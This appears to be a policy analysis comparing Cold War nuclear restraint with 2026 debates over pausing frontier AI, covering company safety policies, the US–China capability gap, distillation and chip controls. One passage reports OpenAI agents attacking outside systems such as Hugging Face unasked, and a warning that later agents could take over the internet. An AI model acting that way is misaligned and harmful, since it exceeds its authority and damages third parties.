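The Soviet Union reciprocated most quickly in its final months. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and bases abroad. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had destroyed everything it promised to. But a coup had almost overthrown Gorbachev in August and the Soviet republics were breaking away, so both governments badly wanted the Soviet weapons back in Russia under guard.

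### What the cases have in common

| Restraint | Could the other side see a breach? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Mostly | United States finished its tests, then agreed to stop |
| Joint test halt, November 1958 | In the atmosphere, yes; underground, not always | Held for almost three years, until Khrushchev ended it |
| American halt in the atmosphere, June 1963 | Yes | Treaty within two months |
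| American delay of missile defence, 1967 | Yes | None until the United States began to build |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly at all | Treaty, then secret expansion |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | None |
| American withdrawal of short-range weapons, 1991 | Only in part | Similar withdrawal within eight days |

Governments mostly matched restraint when they already had their own reasons to stop. This was true of Khrushchev in 1963 and even more so of Gorbachev in 1991. The other side's restraint affected when they stopped and made stopping easier to defend at home, but there is no good evidence in any of these cases that it made them want to stop. The American response to the Soviet halt in 1958 comes closest, and that halt influenced Washington mainly through foreign opinion, to which Washington was more sensitive than Moscow.

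Being able to verify restraint helped, but it did not decide the outcome. The worst failure was the one that nobody could check, yet Reagan ignored a halt that American instruments could observe, and Gorbachev matched a withdrawal that he could only partly verify. CNA compared three attempts at nuclear cooperation and found that they succeeded when neither side expected to lose ground, both took a long view, and cheating was hard to conceal. In the cases here, expectations about losing ground explain more than the difficulty of concealing cheating.

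The idea that restraint is more convincing when it requires a greater sacrifice fits these two cases poorly. Gorbachev stopped testing for eighteen months and got nothing in return, whereas Kennedy got a treaty after giving up very little. Kennedy's smaller step may have been easier to match because Khrushchev didn't have to give up much either.

There is also surprisingly little evidence that restraint emboldened Soviet leaders. The best example is Khrushchev's remarks about Kennedy, but those were probably about Berlin. Soviet leaders seem to have viewed the American renunciation of biological weapons as an opportunity or a deception more than a sign of fear. Sakharov's prediction that Stalin would have exploited an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb fits that case better than it fits 1963, where it fits poorly. However, Kennedy's halt to nuclear testing that year was conditional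 and covered only tests that each side could detect.

For the decision of 1950, this record favours Fermi and Rabi's proposal over the majority's, but only slightly, because all these exchanges took place after both countries had hydrogen bombs. Khrushchev could stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963 and still have an arsenal that frightened the Americans. A pledge in 1950 would have required Stalin to give up developing the hydrogen bomb while he was far behind in atomic bombs. Even Khrushchev, with a large arsenal, told Sakharov that the Soviet Union could not risk testing less than the United States.

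## The positions on pausing frontier AI alone

Many people now reason about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at any given time, much as Khrushchev did about nuclear tests. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, called for limits on how fast or how far AI should advance. Both companies had also delayed some of their own training. But neither has promised to stop alone for long, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

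An AI pause is a halt or limit on training or releasing more capable models. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the United States would lose little of its lead over China. If an American law stopped all three, none would fall behind the others, but all might lose ground to Chinese developers. People call both kinds of pause unilateral, but an argument against one often doesn't apply to the other.

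### Why a company or a country might refuse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, explains why a developer might refuse to pause alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead without strong ones, the policy says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

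Every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and has a commercial reason to do so. Amodei himself has also weakened the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If so, a developer that stopped training stronger models would still have plenty of safety research to do, at least for a while. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. So the argument is a better reason not to fall far behind than to stay in front. Money is a harder problem for a developer that pauses, because a company whose models are weaker than its competitors' may not earn enough to pay for the computing power its research needs.

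The usual worry about a national pause is China. In May 2025, The New York Times asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the government could call for a pause. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid "squandering our advantage".

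The Trump administration has encouraged companies to keep developing AI. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

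The fear of China is reasonable, since a government with much stronger AI could gain military and economic power that others might be unable to match later. But if the United States is a year ahead, it can slow down by six months and still be in front. Amodei also writes that companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead. The fear is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose a pause longer than the lead than a shorter one. The length of the lead is a question of fact, and so is whether Chinese developers would also slow down if they had less American work to learn from.

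### What the companies' safety policies promise

Anthropic once promised to pause alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. However, the 2024 text let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

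In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

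Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whose help with research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
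- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is in a close race with a competitor whose safeguards are weak, which is the case that worries people most. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Its promise to hold back when it leads does count as unilateral restraint, but it depends on clear evidence about models that competitors keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

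In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

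Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, DeepMind's chief executive and Amodei have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

These clauses could weaken one another. If one careless developer released a dangerous model, OpenAI might relax its requirements, and Google DeepMind could then cite both companies as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders would at least know about it, but OpenAI alone would decide whether it had met its conditions.

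The companies can reply that a promise doesn't restrain anyone if nobody expects them to keep it, and that stating the exceptions in advance is more honest. That is a fair defence of writing such clauses into a new policy, but a weaker one of Anthropic's change, because Anthropic withdrew a promise that others had relied on, and did so to prepare for a situation that it said had not arisen. The AI blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer put any weight on such commitments from any laboratory.

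### The case for slowing down whatever rivals do

Some people think the leading developers should slow down in any case, because an AI system its developer cannot control endangers everyone, including the developer. In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

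Some employees of AI companies share this worry. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developing frontier AI to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. The analogy is persuasive for a single car, but several companies are developing frontier AI, and everyone is exposed to the risks each of them takes. One company's decision to stop therefore helps only if the others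 do not cause a disaster just as soon.

Whether one company's pause would reduce the total danger depends partly on how the companies' risks combine. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two chances are independent, the total risk is 19 per cent. If one company pauses and the other's risk stays the same, the total falls to 10 per cent. The other company's risk would have to nearly double to cancel that benefit.

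But suppose both companies use the same methods, which will either work for both or fail for both. The total risk is then about 10 per cent whether one company goes ahead or two. If a pause by one leads the other to hurry, and its risk rises to 15 per cent, the pause has made the world less safe, as Anthropic fears. The leading developers use broadly similar methods, which supports Anthropic's argument. However, many accidents depend on how carefully a particular company tests and guards its models, and one fewer company taking risks would mean fewer such accidents.

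Another reason to go first is that rivals may follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." To encourage it, he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he notes that the White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry.

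Competitors can copy the use of outside evaluators without giving up much. They have less reason to copy a slowdown, because each of them gains customers by not slowing down. The delays of 2026 are a small test of this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced new safeguards in August, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the company's next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to eWeek, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. According to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

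Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a model. All of these pauses were unilateral, and each company chose when to end its own. They show that a developer can withstand a brief pause, but they offer little evidence that rivals follow, since Anthropic acted about two months after OpenAI and attributed its delay to its own needs.

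Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It hopes to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models at an increasing pace. Häggström found the offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

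Amodei wants the law to require more. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models. Over six generations, the waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. The real delay would be shorter because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait.

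In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the clearest case for a country to pause first. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

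This plan begins with unilateral restraint and turns into conditional restraint. It answers the charge of naivety, because the United States would resume development rather than let China overtake it. Its weak point is the decision to resume. American officials would have to decide that the talks had failed while Chinese developers were catching up and companies were pressing for a quick decision. China might also keep negotiating while continuing development, particularly if nobody could check what its laboratories were doing.

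### Pauses that depend on others

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi printed the text and stressed that it asks for the means to slow down later but does not call for a slowdown now, a distinction he complained many opponents ignored. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and by one outside count about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's had soon signed it.

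One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that since no actor was willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Under an agreement, a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one, and a government could accept a delay without fearing that it was helping its rival.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made offers of this kind. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to 凤凰网, they argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies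 from falling behind. Landymore suggested sarcastically that Altman, who had expressed worry about the speed of AI, was himself in a position to do something about it.

His joke contains the main objection to conditional offers. A company that will slow down only if its competitors do can call for caution indefinitely without slowing down. The objection is somewhat unfair to Altman, given OpenAI's September pause, but it still applies to the offer. The value of such an offer depends on whether anyone can tell when the condition is met.

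OpenAI suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help decide when a model has reached a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the ability that models gain by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own computer code, so outsiders could not check them. Amodei's embedded evaluators seem more promising, because they would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. This could work among American companies, but it is hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators to its laboratories, or America admitting Chinese ones.

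Proposals for a wider halt depend even more on verification. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It does not call on any one country or company to stop first, and it does not specify who would impose the ban or verify compliance.

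The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute filled in many of those details in a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Because the parties would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners did with them. The institute's researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and its president, Nate Soares, thinks even the July staff letter understates the danger. People with these views have more reason than almost anyone to want a pause on any terms, yet the institute's treaty would bind both rivals.

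The drafters acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist. If the danger is as close as many laboratory staff believe, a treaty may come too late, and those who insist on one could end up with no restraint at all. There have been some early steps. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, urged the American and Chinese governments to use a meeting in September 2026 to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. That month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this would not slow development. The Toda Peace Institute argued that an agreement among democracies would not be enough and called for a United Nations process on verification.

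Amodei's plan combines the two approaches. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, with help from governments because competition law may be an obstacle. He also wants governments to seek an agreement with China. The companies' agreement can still go ahead if the talks with China fail.

### Which proposals are unilateral

| Proposal or action | Does one company hold back before its competitors? | Does the United States hold back before China? |
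|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Yes | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | No | Yes, within the limits of its lead |
| OpenAI's shared standards | No | Left open |
| Lifland's plan | No | Yes, at first |
| Staff letter of July 2026 | No pause yet | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Left open |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | No | No |

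The objection that a pause would let careless companies or China win therefore applies to a kind of pause that few of these people propose. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models also said that the pause should be verifiable and include all the key developers. It called on governments to impose a pause if the developers did not agree quickly.

The worry about China applies most directly to Lifland's plan and to Amodei's own law. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but his law would slow American companies while leaving China free to continue. He can answer that delaying each model by a few months is much less than a halt, and that export controls on chips would slow China in the meantime. So he and Lifland disagree more about how much time is needed, and whether the American lead can provide it, than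 about whether the United States should ever hold back first.

Amodei has also said that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment to stop altogether depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own product, regardless of what competitors or China do. Amodei has not said what evidence would change his mind.

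## Whether slower American AI would mean slower rivals

The waiting periods that Amodei wants American law to require could total a year or more. American companies have rarely been that far ahead of Chinese ones, so they could lose their lead under such a law unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Chinese developers might do so if they had less American work to copy or felt less pressure to hurry. But they could also carry on with their own engineers, chips and models.

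### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into a single index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Late that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145. The best scores had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the nine-point gap was equal to seven or eight months of progress.

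The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI assumed that a model of ability θ has a chance of 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) of solving a task of difficulty δ, so it succeeds half the time when the two are equal. It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks.

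On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. On public tests such as mathematics contests, it did nearly as well as GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's comparison. But when CAISI had both models rewrite programs in another programming language, a test it keeps private, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, even without meaning to, so private tests are probably a better guide. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like American models to be ahead, but it committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to report.

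In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which made America's lead in AI look much smaller. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reported that K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, but Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), suggested that this lead might have collapsed.

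K3 was much weaker at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

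By December the lead looked large again. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was four points. Some of the increase comes from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and long practical tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

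Stanford researchers put the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models at 2.7 per cent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Even a gap this small can represent many months of work when strong models already answer most test questions correctly. On one set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96.

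A gap measured in months depends on how fast the leader is moving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the leaders would have needed about seven months to gain 8 points, so they were evidently moving faster by 2026. If the leaders stopped, Chinese developers would have to close the gap at their own speed, which could take more than four months.

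For most of 2026, then, the American lead was probably between four and eight months, and by December it may have been longer.

### How much of Chinese progress comes from American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It reported over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese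 AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies. They wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distillation formed the core of the companies' strategy and made their development times significantly shorter, but did not say by how many months. Neither this advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out.

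People who know the industry disagree about how important distillation is. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for a report that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

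Anthropic's own numbers give the two insiders some support. MiniMax sent Claude more than 80 times as many requests as DeepSeek did, yet that spring CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The volume of copying evidently does not decide how good a model is. (Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected, and only those against Claude, so DeepSeek may have collected much more elsewhere.)

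A small amount of copied material can also be useful. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and building 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query.

OpenAI's o1 also shows how quickly a follower can respond to a success. OpenAI released the first versions in September 2024 and showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini, released in September, and 143 for the full o1, released in December. DeepSeek therefore took about four months to produce a comparable model.

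It is hard to tell how much of this came from seeing that the approach worked and how much from copying. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the system into revealing it, and Google later stopped displaying its Gemini models' reasoning, probably because it feared the same thing. The American agencies also say that DeepSeek's campaigns helped to train R1. But DeepSeek could have started work on a reasoning model as soon as OpenAI announced one, with or without stolen examples. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but customers and competitors can still see what it can do.

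The argument over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can check. In July Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, according to Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the charge, and some praised K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

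Xia argues convincingly that Moonshot cannot have built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch on the answers of a model that came out two weeks earlier. But Axios dates Fable 5's release to June, which would have given Moonshot somewhat longer. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, so a company can start collecting answers almost at once, and it could use them in the last stages of training. If Anthropic's February report is right, Moonshot had also been collecting answers from earlier Claude models.

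Chinese developers do seem to gain something from distillation, probably several months in some skills. An American pause would not necessarily take this away from them. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their existing ones, Chinese developers could go on copying those until they caught up. They would have to find improvements by themselves only once they reached the frontier. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

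A pause would therefore slow Chinese developers more after they had closed the gap than while they were closing it. This would discourage someone who mainly wants to keep the American lead, but it might be a fairly good argument for pausing to someone who worries about how fast the most capable models improve, whoever makes them.

Open models make it even harder to cut followers off. Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3 by 27 July, and other Chinese companies could build on it whatever the Americans did. Chinese developers can use methods that American researchers publish, but they also publish their own, so a pause in the United States would reduce the supply of new ideas without ending it.

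### Chips and domestic capacity

Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Chinese developers had used such data centres to run Nvidia's processors without importing them. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from six months to 12 or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might slip into 2027.

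Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

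These are some of the best available figures on slowing Chinese AI, but they don't measure the effect of an American slowdown. The delays came from American companies blocking suspicious customers and the US government restricting chips, while American development continued at full speed or close to it.

| American measure | Does American development slow down? | What Chinese developers lose |
|---|---|---|
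| Pause in training | Yes | New American models to copy and learn from |
| Keeping one finished model from the public | Perhaps a little | That model's answers |
| Safeguards against distillation | No | Some answers from every protected model |
| Chip controls | No | Computing power |

Chip controls could still make a pause safer. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind when American companies stop. They would catch up in eight months at their usual pace, or in 16 months at half that pace. Moonshot's fear of waiting a year between releases instead of six months suggests roughly half pace, but only if each release would have brought the same improvement. In this example, the chip controls account for all of the extra eight months. The pause would add to the delay only if Chinese developers slowed further without new American models to learn from.

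The example may exaggerate what the controls can do. Moonshot based its estimate on losing all its overseas computing, which had not happened by late November. It also had a reason to sound alarmed if it hoped Washington would relent or Beijing would help. And the controls could speed up American companies. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones, so some of the computing power that Chinese developers lost may go to their American competitors.

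Reuters reported that Chinese developers used distillation to offset their shortage of chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips and that chip controls therefore limit it, though Anthropic has long supported export controls and would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. The two claims can both be true, because a developer with few chips has more reason to copy but can make less use of what it collects.

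Chinese developers would still have considerable resources during an American pause. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the frontier of Chinese AI. These companies compete with one another for customers, so none could slow down just because OpenAI had.

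Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, however. By one estimate in 虎嗅网, a leading American developer had the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 36 times as many as DeepSeek. Chinese companies used to make up for this partly by being cheaper, but 虎嗅网 reports that they have mostly lost that advantage. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

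Even with so little computing power, Chinese developers could probably reach the present American level within a year or so if the Americans stopped advancing. Going well beyond that level without American models to follow would be harder, because they would have to run the failed experiments themselves. Nobody knows how much harder, since Chinese developers have never had to do it.

### What people in China conclude from American choices

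Information and chips affect what Chinese developers can do. An American pause could also affect how urgently they and their government want to do it. There is much less evidence about that urgency, and most of it concerns Chinese reactions to American accusations and controls.

In July US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. According to a US official who knew about the exchange, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month China also rejected the American claims about Moonshot and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China Daily was similarly confident in October,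 attributing the narrower gap to more developers catching up with DeepSeek.

The December article on 虎嗅网 was gloomier. Its pseudonymous author, 硅基君, wrote that Chinese AI faced a headwind, partly because of the chip embargo and the blocking of distillation. 硅基君 also cited American companies' use of AI to speed up their own research, writing that Claude now led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 per cent.

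The article appeared eight days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for limits on AI development. Chinese readers could have known of OpenAI's appeal, which 凤凰网 had reported. But 硅基君 attributed the gap to what American companies were building and concluded that they were pulling away. This is one commentator's view and not direct evidence of the government's, but it is reasonable. A Chinese reader who saw American executives call for restraint while their models' scores rose by seven points in about a month would have more reason to believe the scores than the calls.

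American policy gave little sign of restraint either. Washington announced new chip restrictions two days before President Trump and President Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and the restrictions took effect on the summit's last day. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the United States meant to stay ahead by holding China back. If Washington later announced a pause but kept the chip controls, they might see the pause as an attempt to preserve America's lead. But Lifland and others who want the United States to slow down first would accompany the pause with an offer to negotiate, and no Chinese government has yet had to respond to a pause and an offer together.

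Some of China's aims would not depend on what the Americans did. Documents Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use throughout Chinese manufacturing. 硅基君 took comfort from Chinese strength in video generation, small models that run on personal devices, and industrial uses. A government that wants better factories has a reason to continue during an American pause. It has less reason to spend enormous sums on overtaking the Americans in the most capable models, so a pause might make that work less urgent without affecting the rest.

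### Two models that their makers held back

American companies have held back finished models at least twice in 2026. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. The British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3 on what was apparently the same 32-step network.

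Other developers soon reached the same milestone. By 23 July four publicly available closed models had beaten the network, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. It also had no safeguards that stopped it from trying such attacks, and Moonshot was about to release it for download.

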